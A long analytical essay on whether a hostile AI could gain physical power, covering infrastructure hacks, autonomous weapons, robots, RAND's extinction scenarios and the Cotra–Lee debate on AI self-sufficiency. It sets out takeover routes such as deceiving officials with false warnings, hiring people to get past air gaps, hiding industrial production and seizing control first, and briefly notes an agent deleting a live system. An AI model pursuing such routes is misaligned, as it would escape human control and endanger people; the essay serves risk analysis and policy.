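An AI can reach machinery through a network only if it can break in or an operator has given it access. It can then use equipment that other people have built and paid for. According to an expert 80,000 Hours consulted, teams that companies hire to test their security frequently get in, even at banks and national energy grids.

In 2023, Lee asked Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert, to name the most important recent hacks with physical effects. Middelsteadt chose three from a span of about 15 years: Stuxnet in 2010, an attack on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015, and a 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. About 200,000 Ukrainians lost electricity, but utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. The pipeline attack hit the billing system, but the pipeline still shut down for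 several days. The list reassured Lee, who thought that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to human existence.

Three attacks in 15 years, multiplied by 100, is 20 a year. If each did ten times as much damage as the one in Ukraine, 2 million people might lose power every two or three weeks. A rich country could probably cope with that if crews could repair the damage from each attack before the next. Lee's calculation leaves out timing, but the danger depends more on how many systems fail at once than on how many fail in a year. Many copies of an AI could attack different targets in the same hour, and a country has only as many repair crews and spare transformers as it needs for ordinary accidents.

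Breaking machinery is easier than running it. An intruder who gains access to a power station's controls may be able to switch it off, but keeping it on takes fuel, maintenance and staff, and the owner can disconnect the controls or cut the cables. An AI could therefore hack infrastructure to cause damage, or to make demands by threatening it, but hacking is a poor way to obtain a working power station.

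Middelsteadt recommends running critical equipment on a separate network controlled by workers on site, which is known as an air gap. An air gap makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, since Stuxnet damaged centrifuges that had no connection to the internet. Middelsteadt also expects defenders to use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Defenders may be slower to benefit than attackers, because power stations and pipelines often keep control equipment for decades and cannot easily stop to update it.

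The 2026 break-ins leave little doubt that AI agents can enter the networks of real companies. But the systems they entered held data, accounts and software, and none of the companies described a model reaching industrial machinery. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, lists access to real-world systems among the things AI would still have to get much better at. Owners may provide that access themselves. Amazon's agent deleted a live system without having to break in, because its job was to repair that system.

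### Weapons

An AI can gain control of weapons by taking over their software or by giving orders that soldiers believe are genuine, or a government can give it control. Lee considers control of weapons one of the most plausible ways for AI to threaten human existence. Militaries could build increasingly automated drones whose control systems later malfunction or are hacked.

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its policy permits such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some have existed for decades, such as the guns on many warships that can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves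 over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen, so they can keep going when the enemy jams the radio link.

A single weapon of this kind gives an AI little power. The warship's gun protects one ship, and a drone that guides itself for its last kilometre is soon destroyed. Command software is more dangerous because it assigns targets to many weapons at once, and whoever controls it controls all of them while crews keep them fuelled and armed. A reader of 80,000 Hours' article objected that practically all existing military equipment has some manual components. An AI that seized a fleet of aircraft today would still need ground crews to service the planes. The crews would soon stop if they knew what had happened, but they might continue if the orders looked normal.

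Armed forces have reasons to reduce the human role in attacks. Suppose one operator approves attacks for 100 drones, and each drone needs a decision every ten minutes. The operator has six seconds for each decision. An army that removes this step can fly more drones with the same staff, and its opponents will feel pressure to do the same.

In early 2026 this became a public dispute in the United States. The Fortune article reports that the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow its AI in lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not want its AI in weapons "without humans in the loop". Giesea observes in *Is human control over AI even possible?* that such phrases have spread faster than agreement on what they mean. A human in the loop could be an officer who studies the evidence and chooses each target, or one who has six seconds to stop an attack that a machine has already planned.

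Governments have been clearer about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are policy statements that a later government could drop, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check that it is complying.

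Keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch does not prevent an AI from influencing the decision. A president who receives a warning of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond and cannot check the sensors personally. If AI systems interpret the radar data, summarise the intelligence and draft the options, a false report could lead the president to give a properly authorised launch order. To do this, an AI would need access to the warning system or the trust of the people who run it, but not the launch codes.

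### Vehicles and robots

Robots would let an AI move things without persuading anyone. The AI would need control of their software, and somebody would first have to build enough robots of the right kind.

Driverless cars are the clearest example of machines that already move among the public under software control. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is good evidence about everyday accidents, in which one car misjudges one situation, but hardly any evidence about the risk of a hacker or a faulty update affecting every car at once, because that did not happen in those miles.

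California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt, then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Cars that share the same software can evidently make the same mistake, as copies of an AI model can. The case also shows human control working, since a regulator and a company halted Waymo's driverless freeway rides almost at once. This caused little disruption because passengers could use another road or another car. Halting driverless vehicles would be much harder in a city where most delivery vehicles and ambulances had no driver's seat.

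Humanoid robots have improved quickly at some things. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes one that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. The winning robot in 2025 took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. But the 2026 robot had a lane to itself on a route that its makers had mapped in advance, and people followed it in case something broke. The race tested speed and balance, but not the sensitive hands and ability to deal with surprises that a robot would need to repair a pump in an unfamiliar basement.

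Butterick, in *Domination*, argues that building humanoid soldiers would be economically irrational for a hostile AI because simpler and cheaper methods are available. Ordinary machines with other jobs are a more realistic concern. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could work with people, who might not realise what they were doing, to manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden ways for the AIs to take control. The owners would then pay for the robots, distribute them and keep them charged. This plan would be less useful with fewer robots, so its importance depends on how fast their numbers grow.

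### Keeping physical systems under human control

Lee wants human control of the physical world to be the main defence against a hostile AI, an approach he calls physicalism. People would protect power stations and factories from hacking, keep human operators in charge of military drones, and be cautious about introducing driverless cars and humanoid robots. He suggests that driverless cars might have a manual override for passengers, and that governments might limit the number of these cars if nobody can make them secure.

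Much of this is worth doing whatever one thinks about AI takeover, because terrorists and foreign governments attack the same systems. Like withholding autonomy, it does not require knowing an AI's goals. Lee thinks limiting the harm a rogue AI can do is easier than preventing any from existing. In his 2025 review, he adds that defenders would have AI too, and could use instructions or further training to make a copy of a leading model help them against the rogue one.

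The proposal is better suited to machines than to people. A separate network protects a pipeline's controls from an AI on the internet, but not from a technician who follows the AI's instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can hire someone to provide physical presence or access that depends on a person's identity, and so get past the technical limits on its own software. The paper adds that people may approve a recommendation just because the agent sounds confident. At Andon Labs, people reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee because studying Luna was their job. The manager of an ordinary chain of shops would have less time for such a review and less interest in doing it.

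Karnofsky raises a more basic objection in his essay, that people will give AI physical control because they benefit from it. He expects companies to use AI in high-level decisions and perhaps to operate large numbers of vehicles and robots. He also expects armed forces to use it in drones and aircraft. Hostile AIs could then wait while their owners gave them control of more equipment. Lee accepts that automation could make a takeover more plausible, but in 2023 he expected automation to take decades, leaving plenty of time to change course.

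The physical part of Lee's forecast has so far held up better than the rest. In late 2026, driverless cars were still losing access to freeways, and the record-breaking robot ran with a support crew. AI has moved much faster into work that directs people and money. Within about three years of Lee's essay, an agent was interviewing job applicants and spending from a company card. A city could therefore have almost no robots but a great many workers who take their instructions from software, and rules based on the number of machines would miss this.

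Automation can also remove people's ability to take back control. Ukraine's utility workers ended the 2015 blackout quickly because the grid could still be run by hand and they knew how to do it. A power company that removes its manual switches and lets those workers go saves money every year, and the loss isn't visible until the computers fail. Regulators could check that manual control still works by requiring operators of critical systems to run them for a day without the software, as hospitals test their emergency generators. The tests would be expensive and unpopular, and would have to continue long after most people stopped seeing the need for them.

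Enforcement is easiest when a machine has a known owner. California could restrict Waymo in a day because the company needs the state's permission to operate and its cars are easy to find. An AI that worked through hired strangers would have no fleet to take off the road. The workers could not tell the authorities that their small, legal-looking jobs were connected, so the authorities would have to notice this themselves.

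## Whether existing means could kill everyone

If an AI gained control of weapons, laboratories or factories, whether it could kill everyone would depend on how destructive they were and how many people they could not reach. The most direct study of this question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. They asked only whether an AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would try, and they did not count anything short of extinction, such as the collapse of society.

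The team started with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. A single convincing scenario would refute this, so they tried to find one. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to human existence.

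### RAND's three scenarios

#### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with these weapons. Even if an AI could launch them all, the team thinks some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, a period of cold and darkness caused by smoke from burning cities. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

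In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. In one of the grimmer models he cites, a war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people and leaves about 3 billion alive. Another group of modellers expects less soot and milder effects.

#### Pathogens

The RAND team could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length. Natural plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without threatening the species, but the team thought engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could help them spread around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut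 themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, so an AI would have to reach them or kill them in some other way.

Other experts' estimates vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one paper that calls the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the coming century. Both are largely personal judgements, since nothing like this has ever happened.

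#### Deliberate heating

The team thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, last for hundreds or thousands of years, and can be mass-produced. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them (less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year) would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live.

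The study describes this as a true extinction threat that could falsify its own hypothesis, though the team was unsure what part AI would play. Making the gases would take a large industry, and an AI would have to hide both the production and its effects from the people who monitor the atmosphere. Of the three scenarios, this one has the most convincing physics but may be the hardest to carry out in secret. ÓhÉigeartaigh's discussion of climate covers warming from ordinary emissions, so his review does not provide a check on this scenario.

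The RAND study's hypothesis covered any tool an AI might have, but the team examined only three, and one of those may refute it. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that nobody has developed yet could be the greatest direct risk of extinction. The RAND study better supports the narrower claim that killing everyone with existing means would be very difficult and would not happen by accident.

### How few survivors extinction allows

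The world has about 8.2 billion people. If a disaster kills a share d of them, the number of survivors is 8.2 billion × (1 − d).

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | About 4,900 |

The last row matters because the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. RAND's threshold is similar, since Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

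Reducing the population from 8.2 billion to 5,000 means dividing it by 1.64 million, and a disaster that kills 90 per cent of people divides it only by 10. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Six disasters in a row, each killing 90 per cent of the remaining people, would still leave 8,200 alive.

The last survivors would also be harder to kill than the average person, because they would be the people who lived on remote islands, had bunkers or were naturally resistant to a disease. Suppose a pathogen reaches a share r of humanity and kills a share f of the people it reaches. It kills r × f of the population, so both r and f have to be above 99.99994 per cent to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in 10,000 would leave 820,000 people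 alive. One team in the tournament noted that the world's uncontacted peoples probably number about 10,000, which is twice the 5,000 limit.

The RAND team acknowledges that using several methods together would help an attacker. If one person in 1,000 survived each of two methods, and the chances were independent, one person in a million would survive both, or about 8,200 people. In practice the number would probably be higher, because living somewhere remote protects people against many dangers at once. ÓhÉigeartaigh still considers extinction "a very high bar" when several threats combine.

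Survivors might die out later, however. The RAND team points out that a small population in a ruined world would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Where the survivors were would also matter, since five thousand people in one fertile valley would have better prospects than a hundred groups of fifty that never met.

The tournament's forecasts reflect how much harder it is to cause extinction than catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. They asked specialists in each danger and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The figures below are each group's median estimates of how likely AI is to cause catastrophe or extinction by 2100.

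| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% |

Extinction was therefore about a fifth as likely as catastrophe in the first group's view and a quarter as likely in the second's. For nuclear war, superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe but a chance of extinction only about a tenth of their figure for AI. That makes extinction from nuclear war about a hundredth as likely as catastrophe. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the difference arises because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, which a nuclear winter could not do.

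The percentages deserve little weight. The forecasters gave them before ChatGPT came out, and one participant quoted in the essay noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. The contrast between AI and nuclear war is more useful because it rests on a difference between the two dangers that has not changed since 2022.

### The four conditions

From its three scenarios, the RAND team drew up four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

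- the objective of causing it
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the plants that make chemicals
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last condition follows from the arithmetic. Someone or something would have to kill the survivors after society had collapsed, when the power stations and data centres that AI relies on today would almost certainly have shut down too.

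The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. It also thought that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Such an AI could still fail, because people would fight back and it might make mistakes.

The fourth condition, surviving without people, does not fit every scenario equally well. The Sociable lists the minimum an AI would need to heat the planet deliberately as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective, and leaves this condition out. A gas that stays in the air for centuries keeps heating the planet even if the AI that made it stops running, so the AI would need human support only until the damage was done, unless it wanted to exist afterwards.

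### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, thinks the study starts from the wrong question because the threshold that matters is loss of control, which would take far less killing than extinction. Those who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and disable enough of their opponents' ability to fight. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction, if that were its goal, by any means and over any length of time.

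The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. At the same rate, about a million deaths would be enough to make the whole world surrender.

The example shows that governments can surrender long before most of their people are dead, but it makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an invading army that was already in their country and could clearly do the same to other cities. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, or at least a convincing threat. The occupation also ended after five years because the Allies defeated Germany. The Observatory's argument requires permanent control, so no power able to end that control could remain.

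If control did last, time could make up for a lack of destructive power. A population that shrank by 2 per cent a year would fall from 8.2 billion to below 5,000 in about 700 years, yet no single year would have met the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. A defender of the Observatory's argument pointed to past genocides, in which regimes that controlled a population killed very large numbers of people with simple technology. Bunkers and remote islands protect people well against a temporary disaster, but much less well against a ruler who can search for centuries.

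One reader replied that the Observatory had changed the standard for judging RAND's work. The reader said that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction, and that losing control of the world to an AI would not make a nuclear weapon any deadlier. The reader also thought critics should describe a concrete strategy that RAND had overlooked, since even a very intelligent AI has a limited set of tools.

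The reply is right about what RAND studied. A finding that nuclear weapons cannot kill everyone is useful and holds whoever controls them. But the reply does not justify the broader conclusion that AI would find it very hard to wipe out humanity. That conclusion depends on people being free to isolate themselves, hide and organise a response, and a population that had lost control might not be. The demand for a concrete strategy is also easier to meet than the reader suggests, because the Observatory's strategy of taking power first requires no new weapon.

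RAND researchers have disagreed about how serious a threat AI is. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports on a panel where Boudreaux and Alstott argued that AI threatens humanity's future and that extinction is not the only way it could do so. Welburn and Kalra did not think AI was an irreversible threat at the time, and Kalra stressed how resilient humanity has been.

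Public estimates of the danger also mix the two thresholds. Axios points out that when people in the AI industry give their "p(doom)", some mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, for example, is for a catastrophic outcome. It can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, because the two figures are for different events.

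### Which conditions survive the objection

The condition that an AI must have extinction as an objective changes more than the others if the AI already runs the world. The condition makes sense for a sudden attack. Several of the tournament's forecasters argued that an AI would have no reason to track down isolated villagers who posed no threat to it, so only one that specifically aimed to kill everybody would do so. But an AI that already ran the world could kill them without trying to. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, indifferent to whether people survive. Such an AI would still need a goal that left no room for humans and the freedom to pursue it.

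An AI would still need to control physical systems, though they might be different ones. An AI that meant to rule would first need enough physical power to defeat or deter its opponents, or enough people willing to obey it, but it would not yet need a means of killing everyone. Afterwards it could use whatever the world's factories could make, including things that do not exist today.

Concealment matters mainly before an AI takes control. RAND's heating scenario requires years of secrecy because governments would otherwise shut the factories. If no government could shut them, the AI would need much less secrecy. It might never need to deceive people who had gradually and willingly handed over their decisions to AI. Persuasion would stay useful for longer, because an AI that still depended on human workers would have to keep them working by paying, misleading or frightening them.

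An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would still need to operate without human support, but how soon it would need to do so depends on how it acted. In a sudden attack, it would have to be self-sufficient before it struck. If it had already taken control, it could rule for decades while people built the machines that would replace them, but it would have to finish that work before the last people who could maintain it died. Self-sufficiency is therefore a condition for extinction but not for permanent disempowerment, in which people are still there to do the work.

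How much the objection lowers the bar therefore depends on whether people could take back control. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined drastic responses to an AI that had spread around the world, such as a global internet shutdown. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found none of them reliable. This supports the Observatory's view that prevention matters more than recovery. But people under an AI's rule could also exploit its failures or its need for their labour, so the finding does not show that they would be unable to regain control for centuries.

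The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Axios, concludes that current AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, so they could not yet do what the Observatory fears. The report came out before companies disclosed that summer's break-ins, but none of the agents involved came close to taking control of a country.

The choice of threshold affects what governments should do. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over a highly uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases that could overheat the planet, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would limit the harm that any human or AI attacker could do and make a sudden attack by an AI less likely to succeed. The Observatory considers RAND's approach irresponsible because it amounts to waiting to see what happens. Limits on weapons and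 chemicals last only as long as somebody enforces them, and an AI that had taken over the governments responsible could lift them.

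## Surviving without human labour

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations and make the chips it needs. No AI system is close to meeting RAND's fourth condition, the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. How soon one could meet it depends largely on robots and factories, and informed estimates differ by decades.

### What would happen to AI if everyone died

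AI Impacts makes the basic argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). The post responds to Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second, and points out that both sides can lose a conflict.

An AI left alone in the world would probably lose electricity before anything else it needs. Power stations need fuel, and operators have to match supply to demand. Without people, much of the grid would probably fail within days, and the backup generators at data centres would stop when they ran out of fuel. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, until a part broke that the AI could not replace. Pumps, transformers and cooling systems wear out, and their replacements come from factories that also need electricity and spare parts.

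The chips would wear out too. AI Impacts puts their working life at about five to seven years. An AI might keep running for longer by leaving most of its chips switched off as spares, but it would eventually need new ones. Cotra lists the steps: extracting very pure quartz from specialised mines, making silicon wafers from it, and etching circuits into the wafers with lithography machines. The AI would then need buildings for the chips and new power sources to run them. Each stage of chip making depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, so the AI would also have to run ships and ports.

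Robots would have to do all this work, and other robots would have to build and repair them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that robotics was developing far more slowly than AI and probably always would, because machines can't be copied almost instantly, as software can.

AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently clever AI might learn every step for itself, but argues that the AI could not be sure of its skills until it had tried them, so killing everyone first would risk its own future. Practising beforehand would risk detection, because an AI running its own chip factory would be much easier to notice than an AI lying about its goals.

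One reader complained that the post exaggerates the difficulties because it isn't written from the perspective of an AI trying to solve them. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

### Cotra's milestone

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed the self-sufficient AI population as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, which people define in many ways. Her test is whether the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

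To survive without human labour, AIs would have to do more than keep existing infrastructure running. They could at first run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but further growth would require more mines, factories and power stations. They would have to find new materials when the old ones ran out and cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. They might also have to protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

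The milestone depends on what people let AI do as well as what it can do. Suppose an AI could operate robots well enough to build and maintain power stations, but people still did that work. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed.

Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects it to make little difference to the date. She thinks that once AI can do every part of its own production, companies will race to use it, and regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years. AI companies are lightly regulated and keen to automate, so they and chip designers will probably move quickly. Mines, ports and electricity grids may be slower, because they have their own regulators and take longer to replace equipment. Cotra answers that AI companies could take over the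 work of suppliers that lag behind.

She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether one exists, because people will still be doing odd jobs throughout the industry and it will be unclear whether the AIs could replace them.

### The debate with Lee

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who thinks physical power is the weak point in stories of AI takeover, challenged this forecast in a conversation with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). Lee puts the chance that AI will be self-sufficient within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never will be at 10 to 20 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years.

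Lee bases this mainly on his reporting about robots. Six years earlier, he had watched the company Starship deliver lunches with small wheeled robots and concluded that the robots would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are not everywhere, even though they needed no technical breakthrough. Waymo's software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

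#### Hands

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which people judge with the help of the many touch sensors in their hands. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their intelligence, as she believes it was for driverless cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful almost at once, whereas if Lee is right, engineers would first have to design better hands and build new robots.

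The interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested that other sensors might make up for a poor sense of touch, as laser sensors make up for the limits of cameras in driverless cars. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra does not claim to know how good robot hands are. She would like to see a graph of their progress and to know whether anybody could build a great robot hand for $100 million.

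#### Repair

A working robot prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee thinks it would never be worth buying a robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out.

An AI in a world without people would not need to make a profit, but each of its robots would have to do more work in its lifetime than it takes to make and maintain a replacement, including the mining and power supply. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 hours before it fails for good, and replacing it takes 1,200 hours of robot labour. Even if the robots did nothing but build more robots, each generation would be 83 per cent as large as the one before.

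#### Tacit knowledge

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. She adds that AI may also learn well enough to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

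Lee is less sure that replacing workers in chip factories would be profitable. He expects that the factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to deal with faults, so replacing them might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. This shortage gives companies a strong reason to capture what TSMC's experts know, but much less reason to do the same for the thousands of suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn that work.

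If every human died, the AI would also have to learn quickly how to restart chip production. If its chips lasted five to seven years and restarting production took 20, it would probably run out of working hardware before then, unless it had stored a large supply.

#### How many people AI still needs

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how that number falls, because once AI systems needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to sustain them.

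The number of people needed could fall a long way without reaching zero. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, because a person who carries parts to a fixed robot costs less than a robot that can walk. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work of 50 million people, the remaining work would still require 500,000 people. They would also have to be in the right places, such as at a mine in Chile, or up telephone poles and under buildings to connect cables.

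For this reason, Lee treats humanoid robots as the main warning sign. If robotics advanced rapidly but produced few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra thinks specialised machines could also replace much human labour, so she would watch how much of the chain is automated by any means.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker milestone, in which an AI directs a human workforce. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and they would not need to be specialists because the AI would tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. When Cotra suggested that a thousand people might be enough, Lee said it would take far more, probably tens of millions, and he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

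Such an AI would not need good robot hands or durable robots. It would still need the knowledge that Lee thinks is hard to write down, but skilled workers could supply that knowledge as long as they cooperated.

### How fast robots are multiplying

Cotra and Lee agree that the number of humanoid robots is worth watching. Cotra assumes in the debate that factories make about 10,000 a year, and Lee talks of needing 100 million or a billion. If output starts at 10,000 a year, the time it takes to reach 100 million a year is:

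years = doubling time × log₂(100 million ÷ 10,000)

If output of humanoid robots doubled every year, it would grow roughly 10,000-fold in about 13 years. The world would then be making roughly as many humanoid robots as it now makes motor vehicles.

Annual output of humanoid robots is already well above 10,000. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research, also a research firm, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000.

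Forecasters expect growth to slow. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, so output would double about every 1.3 years. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030.

| Output in the first year | Time to double | Years to reach 100 million a year |
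|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 year | 13 |
| 54,000 | 1 year | 11 |
| 54,000 | 1.3 years | 14 |
| 54,000 | 2 years | 22 |

Estimates of the starting figure vary. For the first half of 2026, TechNode gives a worldwide total of about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report another Chinese count of more than 40,000. The highest figure is about twice the lowest, so choosing the wrong one shifts the answer by about one doubling. The growth rate matters much more, and nobody knows whether it will hold for a decade. That depends on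 whether buyers want the robots and whether supplies of motors, batteries and metals grow as fast as the factories.

The calculation also leaves out how long the robots last. If each worked for ten years, output of 100 million a year could eventually maintain a billion of them. If each lasted a week and could not be repaired, the same output would keep only about 1.9 million working at any time.

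It also does not account for what the robots can do. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and producing training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent, and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent. Most of today's humanoids therefore contribute nothing to the upkeep of AI, and the people who build them are still part of the labour that AI depends on.

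Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or more of them, which is close to the results in the table. He and Cotra disagree mainly about whether that period has begun. If today's robots count as the start and output doubles every year, factories will have made about 28 million by the end of 2034. Cotra thinks AI now relies on a similar number of people, so her ten-year forecast is arithmetically possible. But most of those robots would still have to be working, and each would have to replace a person, which present models cannot do.

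#### Once robots can build robots

Growth could speed up once machines did all the work of making more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In a more technical series, Binder allows for further changes, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. His central estimate in *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* is that the economy could then double in four to eight months at its fastest.

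These figures describe an economy that already needs no workers, so they do not help determine when AI could do without people. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. Humanoids would be in demand early on, since most equipment is designed for human workers. Later, redesigning the equipment around specialised robots would be more efficient.

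### Self-replicating technology

An AI might also become self-sufficient without hundreds of millions of robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines such machines reproducing within hours, as bacteria do, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI that could run on them would no longer need chip factories or quartz mines.

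Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves without a factory, but we can't infer from them whether anyone could design a version able to run an AI, or how long the research would take. Lee expects that a clever enough AI would work something out eventually, but thinks it might need a completely different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers build aircraft that outperform birds in many ways but are nowhere near making a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird.

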